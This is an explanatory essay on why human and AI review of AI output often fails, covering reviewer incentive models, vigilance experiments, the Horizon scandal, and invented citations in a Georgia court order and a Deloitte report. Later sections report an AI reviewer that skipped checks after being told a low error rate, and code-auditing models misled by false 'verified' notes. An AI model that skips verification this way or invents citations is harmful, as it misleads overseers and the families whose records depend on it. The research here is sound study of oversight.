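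Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable AI agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people relax and its failures are harder to notice. A person can step in usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it did and have enough control to change it. Without these, the person becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when the system fails.

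Governments often require human review anyway. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. Green argues that such policies can do harm by giving agencies false confidence in faulty systems, and proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their reviewers improve decisions, and to win public approval, before using a system.

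### Why careful checking may not pay

Even a reviewer who could catch most errors may have little reason to try. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer c in effort, the output is wrong with probability p, and the check catches an error with probability d. If the reviewer earns a reward only for catching errors, checking is worth the effort when the reward is at least

c/(p × d)

With c = $1 and d = 80%, the reward has to be $25 if 5% of outputs are wrong and $1,250 if 0.1% are wrong.

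Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they find that a company may sensibly respond by limiting its use of AI, accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

At an error rate of 0.1%, a careful reviewer catches an average of 0.8 errors per 1,000 outputs, so a reward of $1,250 per catch costs the office an average of $1 per check. But the reviewer has a 45% chance of catching nothing in 1,000 checks and earning nothing for that work. The office also has to confirm that each catch is genuine.

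Costs rise much faster if the office pays for every output that turns out to be correct. Careful checking raises the chance of a correct output only from 99.9% to 99.98%, so the bonus again has to be $1,250 to make the effort worthwhile. But the office now pays it on nearly every output, which comes to about $1.25 million per 1,000 outputs. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the cost of such a bonus grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Under any rule that bases pay only on the number of correct outputs, however complicated, the cost of keeping reviewers careful grows without limit as the software improves.

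If a missed error costs the office $400, it shouldn't pay $1,250 to catch one. The formula for the reward rearranges the rule for imperfect reviewers, under which an office should review only outputs whose chance of error is high enough. The office can therefore avoid the paradox for many reliable outputs by not reviewing them. The paradox matters most when an error would do enough harm to justify review, but the harm falls on someone other than the reviewer.

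The model also assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort. A caseworker who has met families affected by wrong payments may check carefully without a bonus, so finding out how many errors people catch requires experiments.

### How many errors people catch

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors were asked to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before sending them. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

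On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. For each wrong draft, at least 65% of the doctors missed the error and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

The experiment was small and had no comparison group writing replies without AI, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made on their own. Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. But the experiment suggests that an edited draft can still contain a serious error.

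Reading a number from a table should be easier. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten figures described as the AI's, though the researchers had prepared them and made some of them wrong. The share of errors that people caught depended heavily on the type:

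| Error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that broke the written rules for what to count | 31% |

Staff in a benefits office would probably notice a wage of $1,530 recorded as $1,350 more often than a wage that wrongly includes overtime, even though both mistakes could change a family's payment by the same amount.

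Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or the participants may already have been trying hard. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they changed more correct figures. When participants had to type in the right number after rejecting one, they rejected fewer figures. They therefore missed more errors but spoiled fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was about the same or slightly better.

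Experts don't necessarily do better, especially when a task involves judgement. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten measures. The researchers then showed them an AI's ratings, after changing 26 of the ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted ratings and 10% of the AI's correct ones. They noticed 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

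The 10% rate of objections to correct outputs matters more when errors are less common. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers with these rates would object to 22 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the correct ones, so about four in five objections would be mistaken.

### Rare errors

Reviewers in all three experiments met far more errors than they would with a good AI system. More than a fifth of the doctors' drafts were wrong, for example. Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in a cluttered picture, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. They had become used to finding nothing and gave up too soon.

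In some of those misses, people saw the target but gave the wrong answer by mistake. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could immediately correct their last answer. A benefits office could give reviewers an undo button at almost no cost, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who never looked at the payslip properly.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which people monitored automatic systems. In one, people who had several tasks at once monitored worst when the automation was highly and consistently reliable, but reliability made no difference when monitoring was their only task. Someone who checks payslips between phone calls is therefore probably more likely to miss errors than someone who only checks payslips. In another study, people detected more failures when the automation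 was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate can also affect how hard they look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short financial briefs drafted by another Claude model, each containing nine figures from company filings. Some drafts had one planted error. The reviewer could look up the source of any figure. Its instructions counted each look-up as three minutes spent and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes divided by 600).

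When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it almost always checked either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of the drafts, and at 10% or more it checked everything. Lijo then gave it drafts, 30% of which were wrong. The reviewer let no errors through when it knew the true rate, but when Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures and missed about three quarters of the errors, so 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

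A warning to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified barely helped, since 17.5% of the briefs still went out with errors. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a source that revealed an error, it corrected the error, so it missed errors only because it didn't look.

The test covered one model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about people. But many organisations now use one AI to check another, and they should be careful about including a vendor's accuracy claim in the checker's instructions. An overly optimistic claim can make the checker miss the errors that would have disproved it.

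### When people reject good advice

Review can fail through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine and overlook evidence that it is wrong. It also fails when people override a machine that is right.

In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment, a well-known example of automation bias, 181 professional recruiters each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Some worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time, some with one that was right 85% of the time, and some without AI. Recruiters with the better AI put less time and effort into each application, which Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel".

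Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the results as 72.3% accuracy without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AI groups is small, and Collins doubts that the main finding would replicate. The recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had always followed it. They lost more than ten points by overruling it, so in one sense they relied on it too little.

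*Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators in which an AI tool did better on its own than about three quarters of the radiologists. Radiologists who could use the tool were, on average, no more accurate than those who couldn't. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the AI's opinion as independent evidence even though it was often based on the same information as their own.

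In Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people also resisted advice. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. They had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, from a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

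The rejection rates are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But they report 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). In that case, a cadet whose first answer was right and who kept it after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The same counting would make people look less likely to follow wrong advice, because someone who had already given the wrong answer could not switch to it.

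The experiment is still some evidence that people don't always defer to AI. The cadets' training may have helped them, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. All the participants also gave an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas Biro's doctors started from a finished draft. People may be more likely to defend an answer they have already given, whether or not it is right.

### The error rate of the whole workflow

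To see what a given catch rate means for the records, an office has to combine the outputs it accepts unseen with those it reviews. If A is the share it accepts, s is the error rate among those, and u is the error rate among the outputs that go to reviewers, the final error rate is

A × s + (1 − A) × u × (1 − d)

Suppose the office accepts 90% of its fields, of which 0.5% are wrong, and reviews the other 10%, of which 20% are wrong. Before review, the overall error rate is 0.45% + 2% = 2.45%. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors that reach them, the 2% falls to 0.8% and the overall rate to 1.25%. On 40 million fields, that leaves 500,000 errors, including 320,000 that reviewers missed.

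| Catch rate | Final error rate | Share of remaining errors that passed through review |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.79% | 75% |
| 44% | 1.57% | 71% |
| 60% | 1.25% | 64% |
| 82% | 0.81% | 44% |
| 100% | 0.45% | 0% |

The catch rates of 33%, 44% and 82% roughly match those of the doctors, the teaching experts and the people checking for misspelt numbers. Their tasks were too different from checking payslips to predict the catch rate there, but they give an idea of how much depends on the reviewers. An office that wanted a final error rate of 1% would need reviewers to catch at least 72.5% of the errors.

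An office that audits only the fields it accepted without review would find the 0.5% error rate but miss most of the remaining errors. It should also have a second person recheck a random sample of reviewed fields without seeing what the reviewer decided. This recheck is especially important because later users may trust a record more if a person has approved it.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers never change a correct field to a wrong one. In this example, correct fields in the review queue make up 8% of all fields. If reviewers made 15% of those fields wrong, they would add as many errors as they removed.

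### What might help reviewers

Planting known errors among the outputs could give reviewers more reason to check. Suppose the office plants errors in 5% of the outputs it sends for review and pays $25 for each one a reviewer catches. If checking an output costs the reviewer $1 (c) and catches an error 80% of the time (d), the payment is enough to make checking worthwhile, even if only 0.1% of the software's own outputs are wrong. The office pays an average of $1 per output, and it can easily tell whether the reviewer caught the planted errors because it knows which outputs it altered. Yin and colleagues prove that the effort this encourages doesn't depend on the software's accuracy.

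Their result is theoretical and assumes that reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. The evidence that planted errors help people stay alert is better. Airports have long inserted images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets afterwards, when targets were rare.

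An office can also use planted errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 60 of 100, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An office that planted only swapped digits might measure a catch rate near 80% while its staff missed most of the wages that broke the overtime rules. Any office that plants errors also needs a reliable way to remove the ones reviewers miss before anyone calculates a payment from them.

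Reviewers could instead record their own answer before seeing the software's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. These methods reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestion did, but people liked them less. The teaching experts in Dong and colleagues' study also rated the videos before seeing the AI's ratings, and they kept their own rating in 79% of the cases where the AI's rating was a planted error.

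For payslips, this method amounts to double entry, with one entry made by the software and the other by a person. It gives up most of the time the software saves, and people may stick with a wrong first answer. It makes most sense when limited to a critical field, such as income, on doubtful documents, since typing one number takes only a few seconds.

Making the source easier to check requires no extra effort from the reviewer. The prototype built for US benefits offices does this by showing each field next to the image of the document. In the incentive model, if such a display cuts the cost of a check from $1 to 20 cents, the reward needed at a 0.1% error rate falls from $1,250 to $250.

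Lijo gives a further reason to expect easier checking to help. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work. At that point, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is

κ/(h − f)

where h is the number of minutes that an uncaught error costs later, and f is the number it takes to fix one during review. With κ = 5, h = 600 and f = 10, this share is 0.85%.

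The software's own error rate doesn't appear in that formula. If the software improves from 20% wrong to 5% wrong, the reviewer spends about nine minutes on each output instead of 16 but lets through the same 0.85%. If a better display cuts κ to one minute, only 0.17% get through. Real reviewers are unlikely to balance their time so exactly, but Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weighed the effort of checking against what was at stake. A display can also mislead reviewers. If the software mistakes the yearly total on a payslip for monthly pay and highlights it, the reviewer will see that the highlighted number matches the output.

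The evidence for limiting how much each person reviews is more indirect. Vigilance research suggests short shifts, and the studies that Merritt and colleagues review suggest keeping reviewers free of other tasks. After accounting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors, though time and accuracy had almost no direct correlation. Under a limit, the office must also choose between hiring more staff and reviewing fewer outputs, and that choice gets harder if the number of applications grows faster than the software improves.

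An office can reduce the review load by fully automating the outputs it is surest about, as Moehring suggests. Suppose 0.1% of these are wrong. Reviewers who caught 80% of the errors would lower the error rate by 0.08 percentage points, but if they also introduced errors into one in 1,000 correct outputs, they would raise it by about 0.1 points, leaving the records slightly worse. Automating these outputs also makes errors more common among those left to review, and people are better at finding errors that they meet often. In the workflow example, 20% of the fields in the review queue are wrong, compared with 2.45% if staff reviewed every field.

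Full automation is only as safe as the scores that decide which outputs skip review, so the office needs evidence from audits before it stops checking. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of outputs are wrong. By the rule of three, it would take about 350 random checks with no errors to show that the error rate is that low.

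## How unchecked output comes to be treated as fact

Most people who use an AI system's output, unlike reviewers, don't have the job of checking it. A caseworker who calculates a payment from an income the AI system recorded has to decide whether to open the payslip first, and after finding enough incomes correct will probably stop checking. Each person in a chain of offices can have good reasons not to check, so they can all end up relying on a number that nobody has verified.

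### How checking fades

Suppose the caseworker compares 200 incomes with the payslips and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the caseworker then uses 5,000 incomes a year without checking them, as many as 75 could be wrong. If the caseworker's checks catch only half of the errors, the rate could be about 3%, or 150 wrong incomes a year.

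Stopping the checks may still be reasonable. If a check costs $4 and an error costs $400, checking is worthwhile only while the chance of an error is above 1%. Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/(n + 2) as a simple estimate of the error rate after n clean checks. The estimate falls below 1% after 99 clean checks, so a caseworker who follows this rule would stop there.

If the true error rate is 2%, about 13.5% of caseworkers would get 99 clean checks in a row (0.98^99) and stop checking too soon. They would never find out that they were wrong, because they would have stopped collecting evidence. A caseworker who finds an error early will keep checking and get a better idea of the rate.

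People who stop checking also miss later changes in the error rate. Suppose an update raises it from 0.5% to 5%. A caseworker who handles 20 cases a day and checks one of them will find an error after about 20 working days on average. If the caseworker checks none, errors will come to light only when someone complains, and a household that receives too much money may not complain.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that people can stop checking abruptly, even if they are entirely rational. In their model, a worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how much effort to spend on verifying the AI's work. In one illustration, the worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, and succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Doing the task by hand is therefore worth

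8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 4.5

points, minus the effort it takes. The AI succeeds 65% of the time, so using its work unchecked is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 points.

Suppose doing the work by hand takes 1.75 points of effort, leaving the worker with 2.75, and the worker is too poor at spotting the AI's mistakes for checking to be worthwhile. This worker will hand every task to the AI and leave its output unchecked. With an older AI that succeeded 60% of the time, doing this would have been worth only 2.4 points, so the worker would have done everything by hand. The better AI has therefore lowered the share of tasks done correctly from 75% to 65%. The worker is better off, but the employer and the people who depend on the work may not be.

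### How much people check in practice

In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School reported experiments in which 1,372 people answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be wrong some of the time, and they did so on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, participants were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Many of them must have accepted wrong answers to questions they could have answered correctly on their own.

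Usage data suggest that people delegate more to AI as they gain experience with it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of its programming tool, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had probably switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is still a form of checking, but someone who copies an income from a database can't do it because there is no process to watch.

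Relying on a system may also make people worse at noticing its errors. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people who got direct answers from an AI tended to rely on it more over time. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

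People can also miss errors when an answer is well written. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated chatbots' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so the study can't show whether the evaluators were getting tired or had harder work.

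### What gets lost at a hand-off

Software that reads a payslip may store the income along with a confidence score, an image of the page and a record of whether a person checked the figure. The payment system that receives the income may have room for only the number. In that system, the number looks the same as one that a caseworker typed in carefully.

The lost information can be valuable. In the office whose reviewers catch 60% of the errors in 4 million doubtful fields, 320,000 of the 500,000 errors left in the records are in those fields. A reviewed field is therefore wrong 8% of the time, and an unreviewed one 0.5% of the time.

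Suppose a housing agency copies all 40 million fields and has enough staff to recheck 10% of them. If the export shows which fields were doubtful, the agency can recheck those and cover 64% of the remaining errors. Without that information, a random 10% of the fields would contain only 10% of the errors. A label with only the words "checked by a person" could make things worse, because the agency would probably assume that the labeled fields were the safest.

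Drafts can gain authority in the same way. An AI scribe's note is a draft until the doctor signs it, and then it becomes part of the patient's medical record. If the note describes an examination that never happened, the next doctor may copy it into a new note. Copying was already common before AI scribes. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues found in 2022 that about half of the words in a large American health system's clinical notes duplicated text from earlier notes on the same patient.

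Copies can also look like independent evidence. Suppose three agencies hold the same income figure for a family. If each had read a payslip independently and was wrong 1% of the time, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. If two copied the figure from the third, the chance would still be 1%. A family that disputes the figure may have to persuade a caseworker who sees three official records contradicting a single payslip.

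### The Post Office and Horizon

Because British courts trusted the records of a faulty computer system called Horizon, they convicted hundreds of people. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it to the Post Office, which used it to track the money in branches run by sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster cover it, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting.

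Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for this change, and it began its Horizon prosecutions in the year the change took effect. It secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

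The Post Office and Fujitsu could have checked whether Horizon was at fault. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and in 2010 staff from both organisations discussed a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches. They warned in their note of the meeting that the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. But courts presumed that the system worked, so the Post Office didn't have to prove it, and it had a strong interest in believing it. Sub-postmasters had good reason to check, but they could see only what appeared on their own terminals, so they couldn't produce the evidence needed to overcome the presumption.

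Each conviction also made Horizon look more reliable. After a jury convicted a sub-postmaster in 2010, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues that the case would hopefully deter other defendants from blaming Horizon. Courts later overturned that conviction.

A group of sub-postmasters obtained the evidence through a civil case. According to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze), the judge concluded in December 2019 that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and strongly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and to disclose what it knew. In 2024, Parliament took the unusual step of passing a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

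Changing the presumption has been slower. The government's call for evidence on it closed in April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore the old rule, which would require prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration of the reliability" of their computer evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed a milder version that would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

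She withdrew this amendment too, after talks with the justice minister. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister was determined to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Arbuthnot also quoted a letter in which the minister explained that German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has met formal test protocols. In another Parallel Parliament passage, a peer complained that the government's approach left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable.

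The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, discussed the matter on 1 May. Its *Minutes* (2026) record concern about "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove, in every case with computer evidence, that the computer was working. The committee approved draft changes meant to make parties comply with existing laws on such evidence, and ministers were to discuss them with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The committee signed new rules in June, but its minutes for that meeting don't mention computer evidence. The presumption was therefore still in force in mid-2026.

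The committee's concern is reasonable, since almost every trial now involves a phone record or a bank statement. But the March amendment would have addressed most of it by requiring courts to consider reliability only when someone raised a reasonable challenge. A sub-postmaster would still have needed access to Fujitsu's error log to make a good challenge.

American courts are also unsure how to treat evidence from machines. A proposed federal rule would apply the reliability tests for expert witnesses to machine output offered without an expert, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended taking no action on it for now (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

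### A court order that cited invented cases

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial court in Georgia treated invented cases as law. A woman had asked the court to reopen her divorce because, she said, her husband had not properly notified her of the case. The court refused in an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist. When she pointed this out on appeal, her husband's lawyer didn't address it and filed a brief with 11 more citations to fictitious or irrelevant cases. The lawyer used one of them to support a request that the woman pay the husband's legal fees.

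In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose. The court observed that the lawyer appeared to have prepared the order for the judge to sign. It thought the lawyer might have used generative AI, but made no finding about how the false citations got into the order.

To save time, American judges often ask one side to draft an order. The lawyer, the judge or the judge's staff could have looked up both cases in a few minutes. The appeal court didn't explain why nobody did, but the judge probably assumed the lawyer had checked the citations, as lawyers must, and the lawyer may have trusted the software. Once the judge signed the draft, one side's argument became a decision of the court. A later lawyer could then have cited the real order to support a rule that came from two invented cases.

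The woman's side found the problem because it had a strong reason to read the citations. If she hadn't been able to afford an appeal, the order would probably have stood.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by Deloitte that contained false references. The department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, an independent review of the computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations.

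Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, that he had never heard of and whose title was well outside her field. The book didn't exist. Rudge found many other false references, and the department published a corrected version in October, with 127 references instead of 141. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o, which the original hadn't mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

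Either Deloitte or the department could have found these errors. At two minutes each, looking up all 141 references would have taken less than five hours. Neither has fully explained why it didn't do this, but the department was paying for someone else's careful work and had little reason to suspect the sources were invented. Readers normally take a long reference list as a sign that the writer has read a great deal, but a language model can produce one without anyone having read anything. Readers who didn't know Deloitte had used a model couldn't take this into account.

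The unchanged recommendations may well be sound, since they were also based on the reviewers' own examination of the system. But readers couldn't easily tell which conclusions depended on the false sources, so finding one invented book gave them reason to doubt the whole report.

### Model labels as research data

Researchers often need to sort thousands of documents into categories, and language models can now do this cheaply. They then use the labels as data, and readers of the study may see only the resulting percentages. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 100,000 letters to a benefits office complain about delays. A model correctly labels 95% of the letters that complain about delays and 95% of those that don't.

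Suppose 2% of the letters are complaints about delays. The model finds 95% of these, which is 1.9% of all letters. It also wrongly labels 5% of the other letters as complaints about delays, which adds 4.9%. The researcher would therefore report 6.8%, more than three times the true share.

A larger collection doesn't correct the error. With 100,000 letters, the usual 95% range runs from about 6.6% to 7.0%, so the result looks precise but is still wrong. The error also distorts comparisons. If a reform halves the true share of complaints from 4% to 2%, the measured share falls only from 8.6% to 6.8%, and the researcher would conclude that complaints had fallen by about a fifth.

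Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, corrects this kind of bias. People label a random sample of the same documents, and the researcher uses the sample to measure how far off the model is:

corrected share = model's share in all documents + (human share − model's share) in the sample

Suppose people read 1,000 of the letters and label 20 as complaints about delays, while the model labels 68 of the same letters that way. The model's share is 4.8 percentage points too high in the sample, so the researcher subtracts 4.8 points from 6.8% and gets 2%.

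The table compares this method with using the 1,000 human labels alone. The last two columns give the usual 95% margin in percentage points.

| True share | Share from the model's labels | Margin after correction | Margin with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | ±1.4 | ±0.9 |
| 10% | 14% | ±1.4 | ±1.9 |
| 30% | 32% | ±1.4 | ±2.8 |
| 50% | 50% | ±1.4 | ±3.1 |

When the true share is 30%, the correction halves the margin, and the researcher would need about 4,000 human labels to match that without the model. But when the true share is 2%, the basic method does worse than ignoring the model, because most of the letters the model flags are false alarms. A later version of the method gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative, so with a reasonably large sample they shouldn't make the estimate worse.

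The method treats the human labels as correct. If people see the model's label first, automation bias may lead them to agree with it too often, which would make the correction too small. People should therefore label the letters without seeing the model's answers. The method also corrects only the overall share. An office can learn from it that 2% of its letters are complaints about delays, but thousands of individual letters will still have the wrong label, and anyone who uses those labels to decide which letters to answer first will repeat the model's mistakes.

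### When the downstream user is another AI

An AI system may also have to decide how far to trust a record that it didn't produce. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this with AI models that looked for security flaws in computer code. They also gave the models notes from an analysis tool, some of which they had made false. A false assurance was a note that the code contained a safety check when it didn't, and a false alarm was a note that a check was missing when it was there.

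The study tested 11 model set-ups from four companies on 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. The share of real flaws that models found was up to 19 percentage points lower with false assurances than with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. They sometimes raised it because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

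One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms it received but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the main problem was probably that an assurance didn't prompt the model to check, just as a caseworker who reads "income verified" has no reason to open the payslip.

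Neither kind of false note had much effect on one model, which flagged nearly all code as flawed. The researchers also wrote the false notes themselves and showed each model one function at a time, so errors from real tools could have a larger or smaller effect. Still, the result is a warning for any office that lets one AI system act on another's records, because a false "verified" could be more dangerous than a false "doubtful", which at least prompts someone to check.

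### Links, flags and recalls

A link from each figure to its source can make checking easier for downstream users, just as showing the payslip does for reviewers, but people still have to use the link. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis finding that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have an incentive to look closely. AI models may also fail to use a source they are given. Liu and Gao printed the relevant line of code next to each note, and it didn't help, even though the line contradicted the false assurance.

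Telling a model to be careful was also unreliable. When Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed code with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. A separate checking step worked better. The model first checked every note against the code, then audited the code with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been chance. The extra step also doubles the number of calls to the model. Liu and Gao found that removing the false notes helped less than showing them as refuted.

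An office can build the same kind of step into a hand-off by having the receiving system compare important figures with their sources before it uses them. That works only if the link to the source, the confidence score and the record of any human check travel with the figure. These flags have to be specific enough to help people choose which records to check, such as "read from a handwritten payslip, and nobody has compared it with the image" rather than a notice on every record that AI "may make mistakes". A confidence score of 0.95 can mean different things for different models, so the export should also name the model and give the error rate that audits have found at that score.

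Flags can also be wrong or go out of date. If a caseworker marks an income as verified and the applicant then changes jobs, the flag is worse than having none. A good flag therefore records who checked the figure, against which document and on what date.

When someone finds an error, the office has to correct every copy. Suppose it sends a wrong income to two agencies, each of which sends it to two more, and each of those to another two. There are then 14 copies outside the office. If each agency applies and passes on a correction 80% of the time, about eight of the 14 copies will be corrected, and about half of the eight copies furthest from the office will still be wrong.

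Researchers can keep citing a false result after it has been retracted. Jodi Schneider and colleagues (2020) tracked citations to a fraudulent clinical trial report that a medical journal had retracted in 2008. Of 112 later papers that cited it directly, 107 didn't mention the retraction, even though the notice was public.

A rule in European data protection law is meant to prevent this for personal data. An organisation that corrects someone's data must tell everyone it has given the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It therefore needs a record of who received what, which an office that emails spreadsheets may not have.

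Agencies could avoid most of the copying by looking up the income in one shared record whenever they need it. Corrections would then reach every agency at once, but so would new errors. An agency that had already made a decision would still need to know that the figure had changed. Correcting the record doesn't repay benefits a family has already lost, so a recall has to cover the decisions that used the wrong figure as well as the figure itself.
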